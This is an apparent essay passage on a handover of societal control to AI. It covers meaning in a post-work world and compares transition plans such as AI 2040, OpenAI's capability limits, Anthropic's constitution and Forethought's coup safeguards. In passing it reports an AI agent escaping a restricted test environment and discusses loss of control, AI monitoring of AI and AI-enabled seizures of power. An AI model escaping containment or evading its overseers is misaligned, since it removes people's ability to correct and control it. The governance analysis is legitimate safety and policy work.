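Even a peaceful handover would certainly involve a loss of control, because that is what a handover is. The evidence on this loss is the weakest of the four, since groups that lost their self-government almost always lost it to conquerors. Denmark is a mild exception. In 2007 it merged 239 of its 271 municipalities into 66 larger ones and left the other 32 unchanged, so many well-off people peacefully lost their own town council. David Dreyer Lassen and Søren Serritzlew (2011) compared surveys from before and after the reform and found that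 being in a larger municipality made people feel less able to understand local politics and take part in it. These Danes could still vote for the new councils and for the parliament that had abolished the old ones, which people could not do after a complete handover to AI.

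## Whether life keeps its purpose when nothing depends on people

The Danes whose town councils disappeared still had work to do and children to bring up. If AI did the work better and was better with the children too, people might wonder what their lives were for, even if everyone was safe, rich and in good company.

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks whether life would keep its purpose if superintelligence arrived safely and people used it well. He calls such a world "post-instrumental" because nothing practical would require human effort.

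### Losing a job and losing the point of effort

Bostrom separates two kinds of redundancy, as the philosopher Matthew Hammerton explains in his review of the book (Hammerton, 2024). Shallow redundancy is the loss of paid work. Bostrom thinks a culture that taught people to enjoy art, sport, nature and conversation could largely make up for this loss. In deep redundancy, almost all effort loses its practical point, including what people do for their own benefit.

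An accountant who loses her job to AI can use the time to get fit and learn Italian. Under deep redundancy, tiny robots could condition her body while she slept, and an AI could edit her brain so that she woke up speaking Italian. She could still go to the gym and to evening classes, but she wouldn't need them to get fit or learn the language. These technologies are very speculative, but a weaker version of the problem arises without them, because someone with a perfect interpreter in her ear has less reason to study Italian.

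In *The path to utopia* (2024), an interview on the Clearer Thinking podcast, Bostrom compares practical necessities to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds its soft parts in shape. Without these necessities, he says, it might seem "that there is nothing that we are needed for".

Deep redundancy could occur without a handover. An AI that obeyed every human order could still do everything better than people can, so even if people kept the final say, that would not by itself protect their sense of purpose.

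### A cure, a race and a child

The search for a cure would lose the most purpose, because its main point is to help patients recover. Once an AI has the cure, a researcher can only look for it as a puzzle, and nobody could justify keeping it from patients to give her something to do. In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, the philosopher Harvey Lederman writes that he grew up thinking the prize was to be first, but now doubts that being first matters. He argues that we wouldn't think less of Alexander Fleming's life if we learned that aliens had discovered penicillin thousands of years before him, because Fleming still relieved a great deal of suffering. On this view, the loss that matters is the researcher's chance to help patients.

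Training for a race would keep its purpose much better. Technology could give a runner the health benefits, but nobody else can run the race for her. If a drug made the distance easy, she could refuse to take it. Lederman points out that the ancient Greeks held sprints long after people had tamed the horse.

Raising a child is the hardest case. As Lederman tells it, Bostrom suggests that loving parents might leave it to a robot, because the robot would never snap at the child and it would be selfish to keep the child from better care. Lederman isn't sure, because much of looking after someone consists of meeting small needs, and the value of people doing this for each other might outweigh doing it less well. What the child wants also matters. A robot might teach her to swim faster than her father could, but if she wants her father to watch her swim, a robot can't take his place, even if it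 is more attentive.

### Difficulty that people choose

The race survives because it is a game, which the philosopher Bernard Suits defined in *The Grasshopper* (1978) as "a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A game has a goal that one can describe without mentioning the game, such as getting a ball into a hole. Its rules forbid the most efficient ways of reaching that goal, and the players accept the rules because they make the activity possible. A golfer doesn't wish she could carry the ball to the hole, and a mountain climber would refuse a helicopter ride (New Statesman review, 2019).

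Suits thought that if machines did all the work, only games would be left to do, and that such a life would be ideal. Bostrom's "artificial purpose" is much the same idea. People would set themselves a goal that includes reaching it without the AI's help.

Christopher Yorke objects that we can't sensibly aim for a life made of games when we have no clear idea what the games of utopia would be (described on Danaher's blog Philosophical Disquisitions, 2018). But on Suits's definition, gardening and carpentry would become games once machines did them better, and both are easy to imagine.

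Suits himself raised a more worrying doubt at the end of his book, where the Grasshopper has a vision of people in utopia deciding that a life of games is hardly worth living. They persuade themselves that handmade houses are better than machine-made ones, and that scientific problems the machines solved long ago need solving again.

*The Afterlife*, by the philosopher Samuel Scheffler (2012), helps explain why they might feel this way. A Monopoly player cares about putting a hotel on her square, though she knows it is worth nothing outside the game. Scheffler suggests that people enjoy this partly as a relief from things that really matter, where failure has serious consequences. If little else mattered, people would have less to seek relief from, though he leaves open the possibility that they would play even more, for lack of anything better. Either way, the popularity of chess since computers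 mastered it is weak evidence about a life made only of games, because today's players still have jobs and families who rely on them.

### Withdrawing from usefulness or merging with machines

*In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (Danaher, 2019) argues that people should welcome the end of paid work, and recommends a life of games, family and friends. Danaher accepts that many people like their jobs, but argues that the system of paid work as a whole is bad and getting worse. Employers have arbitrary power over staff, jobs are becoming less secure, and work takes over people's thoughts even at home. Each person gains by taking a job, although most would be better off if nobody had to.

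Danaher adds to Suits's definition the condition that a game must be trivial, meaning that winning serves no higher purpose. What happens within it, including skill, friendship and pain, can still be real. He thinks games would let people work like craftspeople, who care about doing a thing well for its own sake. A potter who doesn't have to sell her pots, for example, can spend a month on one glaze.

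He also recognises the paradox that automation good enough to abolish bad jobs would probably take over scientific discovery and the relief of suffering too, which are among the most meaningful things people do. He once proposed that people merge with machines so that they could go on making discoveries and helping others. He now thinks the technology may come too late or never, and that if it did work, it might draw people back into the world of work he wants them to escape.

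The second problem is an advantage for someone who wants to be needed. But merging helps only while the human part contributes something. For some years after Kasparov's defeat, a person and a chess program working together could beat a program alone. Programs then became so strong that the person had little to add, and someone with an AI in her head might eventually end up in the same position.

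Withdrawal may only replace one kind of dependence with another. Danaher objects to employers' power over their workers, but gradual disempowerment could leave people who live on a basic income with just as little power over whoever pays it.

### Purposes that need a particular person

Some goals require a particular person, however well an AI could perform the task. In Bostrom's example, a woman cares about someone who wants her to do something herself, so she would fail if she gave the job to a machine. He admits that the example is a bit contrived but thinks subtler versions are common. Spencer Greenberg, who interviewed him, mentions a wedding speech. The couple might be disappointed to learn that an AI had written it, even if it was very good. Traditions can also require people to take part, since a religious community wouldn't keep its rituals alive by building robots to perform them.

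Bostrom expects reasons such as honouring one's ancestors to become more important once nobody has to worry about hunger or disease. Such reasons may seem minor while there are children to feed. He compares them to stars, which are there during the day, but the sun is too bright for us to see them.

This is a better answer than games to people who want to be needed, because the couple really would miss something. But it works only as long as people go on wanting one another. One of Greenberg's friends would still rather discuss her problems with him than with an AI, but she doesn't feel that way about all her friends. If AI companions become better company than most people, as Bostrom thinks they might, fewer people will have anyone who wants them in particular.

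People also can't easily create such wishes for one another's benefit. Bostrom suggests that you could give a friend a purpose by coming to want something that only she can do. But if a grandfather learned that his family had broken the fence to give him something to mend, he would probably feel more useless than before.

### Being needed and being occupied

Games and hobbies can keep people fully occupied without making anyone else depend on what they do. A contestant in a box-packing race may make exactly the same movements as a volunteer packing boxes at a food bank, but somebody may go hungry if the volunteer stays at home, whereas nobody outside the race is worse off without the contestant.

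Lederman agrees that something would be missing, because he thinks meeting other people's important needs is good in itself and everyone should regret its end to some extent. But he finds it strangely narcissistic to mourn the end of suffering because it takes away one's chance to be a hero. Firefighters have occasionally started fires so they could put them out, and nobody thinks their wish to be useful excuses it.

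He compares the loss to the decline of the local dialects in the Italian valley where his wife's parents live. The old people grieve for the dialects, but they don't want to return to a time when they couldn't be sure of a meal. He also suspects his own dread comes partly from growing up in a culture that admires work and achievement.

His argument is convincing about disease and hunger, which are bad for the people who suffer from them, but less convincing about needs that aren't misfortunes, such as a baby's need for her parents. If a robot replaced the parents and cared for her slightly better, the baby might gain little while the parents lost one of the most important parts of their lives.

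Feeling needed might not satisfy people if nobody actually needed them. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine that could make you believe you were writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank. He thought most of us would refuse to plug in for life, because we want to do things and not just have the experience of doing them.

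An AI that already had a cure for cancer could similarly build a convincing laboratory and let a researcher "discover" the cure, with all her colleagues in on the secret. She would feel as effective as Fleming, but most people would say the AI had cheated her. Intuitions about Nozick's experience machine aren't entirely reliable, since people may prefer the life they know. When the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students in 2010 to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along, only about half wanted to leave.

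Nozick's example counts against the fake laboratory but not against games. A runner knows that the race is unnecessary, but she really does cover the distance, so she is effective even though nobody depends on the result. Philosophers disagree about whether that is enough for a meaningful life. According to Hammerton, a meaningful life on Thaddeus Metz's theory requires producing something of value, which people could not do if all their effort was redundant. Bostrom replies that it may be enough to love and appreciate what is good, and that intense pleasure and beauty could make up for any meaning people lost. Hammerton objects that Bostrom never explains how to weigh these benefits against the loss.

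### Whether a human future is enough

Much of what people do now makes sense only if others will be around later. Researchers, for example, happily work on cures that they don't expect to live to see. Scheffler asks us to imagine that we will live a normal lifespan but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth 30 days after we die. He thinks a cancer researcher might well lose interest in her work in that case, because a cure may be decades away and would help patients only briefly.

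Almost everybody the researcher loves would also die in that disaster, which might account for her despair. To rule this out, Scheffler borrows the plot of P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which people become infertile and nobody dies early. He conjectures that people would still lose confidence in much of what they did, perhaps even in reading novels or eating well, though they would go on caring about friendship and relief from pain. He thinks the prospect would be a catastrophe even if robots looked after the last generation in old age. If people were offered a drug that would convince them humanity was going to continue, they wouldn't expect it to make their projects worthwhile again.

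If Scheffler is right, people need more than safety and comfort to have a purpose. But his cases are about extinction, and a peaceful handover could leave humanity with a very long future. Unlike in the asteroid case, the cancer researcher would then see a cure arrive, but her work would not be needed to find it.

Survival might therefore be enough, and Scheffler gives this view some support. He thinks it matters greatly to us that human beings survive, even though their values will change in ways we can't foresee and wouldn't always welcome. But he also says that to value something is to "lay claim to the future", because it involves judging how things should go.

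How much control people need depends on what they are trying to do. A novelist can find future readers, and a parent's grandchildren can flourish, whoever governs. Political reformers need people to have the power to change the law. In 1838 the Chartists, a British working-class movement, demanded votes for all men, a secret ballot and four other reforms. Parliament rejected their petitions three times. Five of the six demands had become law by 1918, when nearly all of the original campaigners were dead. Their efforts made sense because later generations could take up the cause and enact it. If an AI had the final say, reformers could only hope to persuade it.

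### How much most people would lose

Very few individuals have ever steered history. Andrew Gelman and two colleagues estimated that an average American voter had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. Medieval peasants had no vote and still had plenty to live for. One could argue from this that most people would lose little if AI took over the final say.

People mostly don't need political power to find a personal purpose. A nurse doesn't go to work to direct the course of civilisation, and a peasant could find purpose without any power. But the peasant's family would have gone hungry without him, so his life doesn't show that people can find purpose when they have no power and nobody needs their work.

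People can also value being part of something they have little influence over. Lederman describes his own research as a "little backwater of human thought", but he understands enough of what others are doing to feel part of a joint effort. He fears he would understand too little of a superintelligence's projects to feel part of them. Similarly, a football supporter who was never going to play for her country would still lose something if her country's team could never enter another World Cup. But one reader of Lederman's essay, who had been retired for over four years, commented that he watches films and plays video games, doesn't look for meaning in his life and is happy.

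Having a say in government might matter more to people after machines had taken over everything else. An AI could draw up a better budget than any parliament, but it couldn't make that budget one that people had chosen for themselves. Self-government would need people to take part, as a tradition does, and unlike a game, it would affect others, so it would be one of the few real jobs left. But voters might also be like a father who insists on raising his child himself when a robot would do it better, and other people, or digital minds, might have to live with the voters' mistakes.

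## What plans exist for the transition

By December 2026, one research group had published a detailed plan that ends in a handover, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly rejected handing society over to AI. Neither company had explained in similar detail how people would stay in charge of systems far more capable than themselves. A complete plan, whether for a handover or against one, would answer five questions:

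1. Who may authorise a transfer of the final say?
2. What tests must AI pass before it receives more authority?
3. Can people reverse the transfer?
4. Who gets the wealth and power that AI creates?
5. What happens to people's standing, social roles and sense of purpose?

Planners have focused most on tests and wealth. Few have proposed ways to preserve people's social standing and sense of purpose, although evidence from Germans who went from unemployment into retirement suggests that income alone doesn't provide either.

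### Delaying superintelligence until 2040

The most detailed plan is *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group led by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, predicted that a race between AI companies would end in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. *AI 2040* recommends its main path, Plan A, which the group calls the least bad plan it knows of. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down enough to get ready.

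In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. The two governments also deliberately adopt "mutually assured compute destruction", which presumably means that each could wreck the other's data centres if the other broke the deal, much as nuclear powers can destroy each other's cities.

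These measures depend on one another. A company with a secret two-year lead could use it to seize power, or could frighten its rivals into racing. If dozens of companies have much the same technology, none can dictate to the rest. But sharing everything also makes it easier to cheat by building superintelligence, so the deal needs inspections and a believable threat. A threat against data centres is more believable than a nuclear one because carrying it out would kill far fewer people, but the lower death toll also makes it less frightening to a government that thinks it would gain everything from superintelligence.

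The slowdown works mainly by holding back better algorithms while companies keep building computing capacity. Large data centres are easier to find and inspect than ideas. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an 80,000 Hours interview with Kokotajlo, explain that the slowdown is meant to gain roughly a decade to solve alignment, spread the benefits and prevent a few people from holding too much power.

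Life would still change extremely fast. In the scenario's economic model, world output grows about 70% a year during the 2030s, or about 200-fold over the decade, even with negotiated limits on AI progress and robot production. A Citizen's Dividend spreads the gains, so the average person's real wealth also rises about 200-fold. At one point only 8% of Americans have jobs, so nearly everyone else depends on the dividend or on property.

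OpenAI has proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in the gains from AI. gentic.news compares it to Alaska's oil fund, which has paid residents a yearly share since 1982. Such payments are only as secure as the law behind them. In 2016 Alaska's governor cut the payment by about half. The next year the state's Supreme Court ruled that politicians could decide each year how much to pay, though Alaskans can still vote out a governor who cuts their payment.

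Plan A leaves ten years to decide whether to hand control of the world to AI systems, and in the scenario humanity does so in 2040. Until then, governments that can inspect and destroy one another's computing capacity can still change course, but after the handover they can do so only if the AI lets them.

A scenario is an awkward form for such a recommendation because it mixes what the authors want with what they expect. They may think a handover is the best ending, or only the best one they consider realistic. If they want it for its own sake, the decade of preparation is a means to it, and they should welcome the handover once the AI is ready. If they merely expect it, they would have reason to postpone it if a longer delay became possible.

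It is also hard to say who has the authority to make such a deal. The United States and China together have about a fifth of the world's population, and Chinese citizens can't vote their government out. Other countries could join the deal, but the two governments would already have settled its main terms.

Plan A's writers don't expect the world to adopt it. A column by the company Timewell reports that they put the chance of it happening at 3% to 15%. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo put it at 5% to 20%, and thought that about a 15% risk of catastrophe would remain even if the plan happened. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* describes it as a wish list. That is fair, but the plan includes a verification scheme, which gives critics something definite to improve on.

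### Secrecy, longer halts and cleverer people

Mowshowitz reports in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that the loudest objection to the plan is that superintelligence isn't coming soon, so there is no reason to accept the drawbacks of a delay. If that is right, limits on today's systems would be a harmful mistake. Limits that applied only above some high level of capability would do much less harm, since nobody would reach that level for a long time.

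A commenter on the group's announcement thinks the plan's politics are underdeveloped. The plan needs political leaders to accept by about 2028 that there is a race to superintelligence and that the race can't be separated from relations with China. The commenter doubts that a US government with this view would leave such a powerful technology in private hands, and asks why it wouldn't take over the country's AI companies. A takeover would make the deal with China easier to enforce, but it would defeat the aim of spreading power among dozens of companies.

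Critics and authors argued at greater length about open research in the LessWrong discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement. One critic fears that researchers who publish freely will discover an algorithm that could produce superintelligence on modest hardware, and that no agreement about data centres could then contain it. He would restrict publication, as the United States has done with research on radar and nuclear weapons, and station Chinese and American officials in each other's laboratories.

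One of the scenario's authors replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks and the companies' safety claims. Another participant pointed out that two governments sharing a secret algorithm could each run it without telling the other. Secrecy would therefore keep the algorithm from everyone except the two parties most able to misuse it. The critic's worry is still serious, particularly for Plan A, because a world that has spent years building data centres would gain far more from a sudden breakthrough in algorithms than a world with few of them.

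Others would wait much longer. The scenario includes an alternative called Plan S, a halt that some supporters hope would last more than 25 years. One of the scenario's authors said Plan S might be better than Plan A. Another participant would restrict the supply of computing power but let algorithms improve. He thinks this alone could gain 15 to 30 years.

A longer halt is more attractive if people have a use for the time. One commenter would use it to make people more intelligent. He argued that nobody should make an irreversible decision while drunk or tired, and that humanity today is in a comparable state. His is one of the few proposals that would protect the first part of human primacy, which is being the most capable agents. He imagined raising everyone's intelligence by three standard deviations, or 45 IQ points. The author he was arguing with thought this almost impossible within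 30 years and very unlikely within 60, even if a ban on AI development held for a century. The author also warned that smarter people might build superintelligence sooner.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. They write that AI should "maximize human empowerment", and give this as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

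OpenAI proposes two principles. The first is that the gap between superintelligence and people should be limited, though the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. The second is that developers should have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each new capability threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. She also notes that OpenAI doesn't say in its post where that threshold should be, who would check that companies obeyed, or what would happen to one that didn't.

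OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probability $p_i$ to the $i$-th of $N$ words that actually appeared, then

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right).$$

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist argues that companies could compare their progress using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, because most of what modern AI can do comes from training it to predict. Lower scores are better, and a model that gave every correct word a one-in-ten chance would score 10. Pachocki published OpenAI's own scores as a first step, although they show competitors how far the company has got.

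Companies would have to use the same test text, which is easy to arrange. Using perplexity to set a limit "relative to people" would be harder. Redwood Research found in 2022 that even fairly small language models predicted the next piece of text better than people did, so by this measure AI passed humans years ago, when hardly anyone thought it could govern. Perplexity also doesn't measure how much more a model can do with better tools, more time or a million copies of itself.

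In *People must remain in control of the future*, his commentary on OpenAI's post, Downes (2026) calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. The second principle could become a real limit if someone set a number and appointed an inspector. The first is weaker because it depends heavily on what counts as human ability. If that includes what people can do with AI's help, every improvement in AI also makes people more able and so raises the permitted level of superintelligence.

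Altman and Brockman also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. They cite OpenAI's September pause in training its most capable models, after an AI agent escaped a restricted test environment, as evidence that the company will make some sacrifices for safety. But in an earlier statement of its principles, OpenAI said it could imagine periods when it would have to trade off some empowerment. It also expected to work with governments at times to solve serious safety problems before going further. The pledge would be easier to rely on if someone outside the company could decide when such a time had come.

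Ball's *The Silent Consensus* isn't an official OpenAI position, but his team there works on the related question of how to restructure a free society so that it preserves individual rights and agency, as he describes it in *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026). He opens that post with James Madison's question about whether "parchment barriers" are enough against the spirit of power. Madison was writing about constitutions, and a company's published pledge offers much weaker protection than a constitution.

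### The dispute over Anthropic

Mills (2026) reported for Axios on 25 November, in *Scoop*, that executives at other AI companies were pushing back against a view common inside Anthropic. According to people familiar with internal discussions, some employees agreed that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems once this is safe. Supporters compared this handover to letting self-driving cars replace human drivers once the cars have proved safer. Mills also described an old company slide that came out during litigation and contained the phrase "utopia ruled by god in a box".

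The article collected other remarks by Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, besides his comment about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. In 2024 he suggested that AI systems might one day lead research teams and give orders to humans. In an essay that year he described a possible economy in which AI systems would distribute resources based on what they thought made sense to reward in people, perhaps drawing on human values. He also argued that fully autonomous weapons might become necessary to defend democracy if its adversaries used them first. But he said there would be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

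Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He said his essays constantly stressed the need for legitimate democratic processes to govern AI. As Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, Amodei opposes giving AI the power to govern but often supports letting it complete particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without building anything different.

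The distinction is close to the one between handover and delegation. It works well for the cancer drug, because a medicines regulator could still refuse to license a drug that an AI had designed from start to finish. It works less well for distributing a society's resources, because a system that decided who got what, with nobody able to overrule it, would be governing as well as carrying out a task. Amodei offered AI distribution of resources only as a possibility, and people might still have been able to overrule the system he described.

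The Straits Times noted that his reply didn't address his earlier remarks. Axios told Castro it stood by its reporting. Mowshowitz, who often criticises AI companies, sided with Amodei on the facts, saying the denial matched Amodei's other public statements. The closest Mowshowitz could find to contrary evidence was the slide, but it came from a 2023 presentation and he doubted it had gone through full corporate approval. He also thought the article's talk of surrendering "some" decision-making power was uncharitable, since anyone who uses a coding agent does that.

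Connor Williams isn't persuaded. He thinks it is reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing, and says that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. But Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at the company, has disavowed what Ball calls the silent consensus.

Axios and Amodei could both be right, because Axios's main claim was about a group of employees and Amodei's denial was about himself. The company's actions are better evidence than either account, since anonymous sources can't establish how large the group is and a chief executive's statement can't prove that there is no such group.

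His rivals have said similar things in public. Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" in November, and Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, said people should not accept one. All three companies sell systems that do more and more work without supervision.

Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objects that nobody voted for companies to build machines that could replace people, and that voters would refuse if asked. The objection applies equally to Altman and Wang. An executive can sincerely want democratic control over what AI does once it is built while giving the public no say in whether to build it.

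### What Anthropic has put in writing

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which it published in January 2026 and uses in training, is a more useful guide to the company's policy than interviews. Under it, Claude should give very high priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current stage of AI development. Claude may object and refuse to take part in something it finds wrong, but it should not lie to its overseers, sabotage their work or try to escape. Anthropic's reason is that training is still imperfect, so a model might have bad values without knowing it.

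According to the document, Anthropic expects to let AI act on its own in more areas as trust grows, but considers irrevocable grants of high-stakes power a much further step. It wants extreme caution about such grants and hopes to avoid making them now. This position leaves a later handover possible, so someone who hopes for one in 50 years could accept it, as could someone who hopes one never happens.

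Training Claude not to resist correction does not ensure that people remain able to correct it. A perfectly obedient system could still leave its owners unable to do without it, for example if officials no longer knew how to draw up a budget. Claude's constitution could therefore help with the last of the five tests of reversibility, whether the AI would stop people from taking back control, but would do little for the other four.

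Amodei's firmest practical proposal is that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, may need limits. He thinks AI's abilities could otherwise grow faster than people can adapt to or control them. Anthropic has said that after training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using it in research on making later models more capable.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer of a 14-day wait so inadequate that he is almost speechless. He optimistically supposes that six more generations of Claude would separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a dangerous level of capability. Six such waits would total 12 weeks. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and a first small step, and it does show that a company can set such a rule for itself. But 12 weeks is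 not long enough for a legislature to pass a law, let alone for a society to decide who should govern it.

### Finding out how far the handoff has gone

Governments can't decide when to intervene if they don't know how much AI companies have already handed over to AI. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and other dangerous behaviour, wants governments to find this out quickly. According to Mowshowitz's summary of its proposal, companies would report how far they have automated the loops in which AI helps to produce the next AI.

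Chan and colleagues' 14 metrics could supply much of the content for such reports. Companies already collect some of the figures, so the extra cost would be small. The reports would be most useful if they recorded which decisions people could still make without AI. A government would also need to decide in advance how to respond to a bad report. Otherwise it might track the handoff in more detail without acting on what it learned.

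Forethought's researchers have focused on who would hold power. In a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warned that a few people with exclusive access to advanced AI could use it to replace the soldiers and officials who might otherwise refuse to help them. They recommend that developers train AI to refuse to assist a coup, that auditors check models for hidden loyalties, and that several institutions share access to the most powerful systems.

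Their colleagues William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argued in the same year that people can't leave every hard question for superintelligence to answer. Somebody may settle who controls AI, what rights digital minds have and who owns resources in space before good advice is available, and those decisions could last. MacAskill has also suggested that new laws and institutions for this period should lapse unless people renew them. That is an easy safeguard against an accidental handover. The parliament that delegated its budget, for example, would have had to vote on the arrangement again every few years.

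These proposals would make a seizure of power harder and keep more decisions open. They would do less to prevent gradual disempowerment, because institutions could all stop needing people even if they shared access to AI.

### What existing law covers

Lawmakers have mostly treated loss of control as a problem with a single system. California's 2025 frontier AI law counts a model evading its developer's or user's control as a catastrophic risk only if this could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. That definition would not cover a population that lost all its influence while growing richer. The law does require large developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, which is a small step towards what Apollo wants.

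The European Union has a voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI. It lists loss of control, meaning that people can't direct, modify or shut down a model, as one of four main risks. The EU's AI Act will require that people can overrule and stop high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing. This is a useful safeguard when people delegate decisions to AI, but it does little to help a benefits officer who can no longer work through a file herself.

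Constitutional law comes closer to addressing a handover. In 2009 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that the German parliament must keep tasks and powers of substantial political importance, however far European integration goes. In 2011, in a case about rescuing indebted euro countries, it added that parliament may not give away its responsibility for the budget through open-ended authorisations. Few countries have such a clear rule. The court was thinking of European institutions, but the same reasoning would count against giving an AI control of the budget.

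### What pollsters have asked

Williams calls handover extremely unpopular, but the 2021 survey by IE University in Spain, in which 51% of Europeans supported replacing some politicians with AI, seems to suggest the opposite. The wording explains part of the difference. The survey asked how people felt about reducing the number of members of their national parliament and giving those seats to an AI with access to their data, so anyone who wanted fewer politicians had a reason to agree.

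Two years earlier, the same university had asked Europeans about letting AI make important decisions about running their country, and about 25% were in favour. That question is closer to a handover than the later one and got half the support, but the surveys covered different countries, so wording may not explain the whole gap. Neither survey covered whether people could take the power back, so neither measured support for a handover.

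In a 2025 poll of 2,000 American adults about building superintelligence, 64% thought that superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% supported fast development with little regulation. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the risks of AI, paid for the poll, and the majority is larger because it combines "not yet" with "never". Still, the result supports Lovely's claim about how people would vote more than the idea that the public is keen to hand over power.

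A better poll would describe three arrangements: an AI that advises elected politicians, one that governs but that voters can dismiss, and one that governs and that nobody can dismiss. It would also ask people to assume the AI governs well. If support dropped sharply between the second arrangement and the third, that would show people care about keeping the final say, not only about good government.

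### Whether rejecting a handover is a plan

Mowshowitz agrees that a handover is a bad solution and thinks most leaders of AI companies know it, but he complains that they have no better one. He sums up their approach as "The Plan is No Plan", saying they talk vaguely about democracy and hope that people will work something out with help from new and wiser AI.

This is a largely fair description of the companies' statements. OpenAI gives no numbers for its limits, and Anthropic's pause lasts two weeks. Neither company has described what an ordinary year would look like in a stable arrangement where people govern alongside superintelligence.

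The best technical plan comes from Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI. Mowshowitz both praises and criticises it. Barak would use AI systems to monitor other AI systems, and give aligned systems enough of an advantage to keep misaligned ones from becoming able to endanger the world. People would supervise the aligned systems. Barak says the plan will fail on the current path because AI capability is growing faster than the means of controlling it. The plan would need a cap on the rate of progress, and he doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

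Another answer is that people don't need a permanent arrangement yet. A country can decline to join a currency union without knowing its monetary policy 50 years ahead, and it can still join later. Similarly, people could delegate to AI in stages, insist on drills and renewal votes, and leave the irreversible decision to their descendants. This plan is incomplete, but it leaves more options open than a handover does.

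Mowshowitz would say that this plan is unstable, since whoever delegates more will overtake whoever delegates less. He is right unless the rivals can agree on a limit and check that the others are keeping to it. Not building superintelligence, the one alternative he doesn't reject, has the same problem because a ban is also a limit, and a stricter one, though a simple ban may be easier to inspect than a cap that rises every year. Nearly all of these proposals depend on verification, and more work on it would probably help the most people, both those who hope for a handover in 2040 and those who hope it never happens.

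Governments could also act without any agreement between rivals, by keeping enough people trained to run essential services, protecting citizens' incomes in law and writing expiry dates into contracts for AI. None of these measures would help people decide what to do with their lives. *AI 2040* has 17 supplements, on subjects from covert AI projects to the governance of space, but none is devoted to people's standing, social role or purpose. A longer halt would preserve most people's present roles, but only while it lasted.

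| Question | *AI 2040*, Plan A | OpenAI's limits | Anthropic's commitments | Forethought's proposals | A longer halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who authorises a transfer? | Begins with a deal between the US and China | "Society", by no stated process | Democratic processes, not specified | No small group acting alone | Nobody, while the halt lasts |
| What tests come first? | About a decade of public alignment research | Proof of safeguards at each threshold, with no numbers yet | More autonomy as trust grows | Audits for hidden loyalties | None needed until it ends |
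| Can people reverse it? | Until the handover in 2040 | Intended, but with no mechanism | Avoids irrevocable grants for now | Laws that lapse unless renewed | Yes, governments can end the halt |
| How do people share wealth and power? | Citizen's Dividend and dozens of leading companies | Public Wealth Fund and broadly distributed power | No settled scheme | Shared access to powerful AI | Much as they do today |
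| What about standing, role and purpose? | No supplement devoted to it | "Empowerment" as a general aim | Perhaps slower deployment where jobs are at risk | Not the main subject | Present roles mostly continue |
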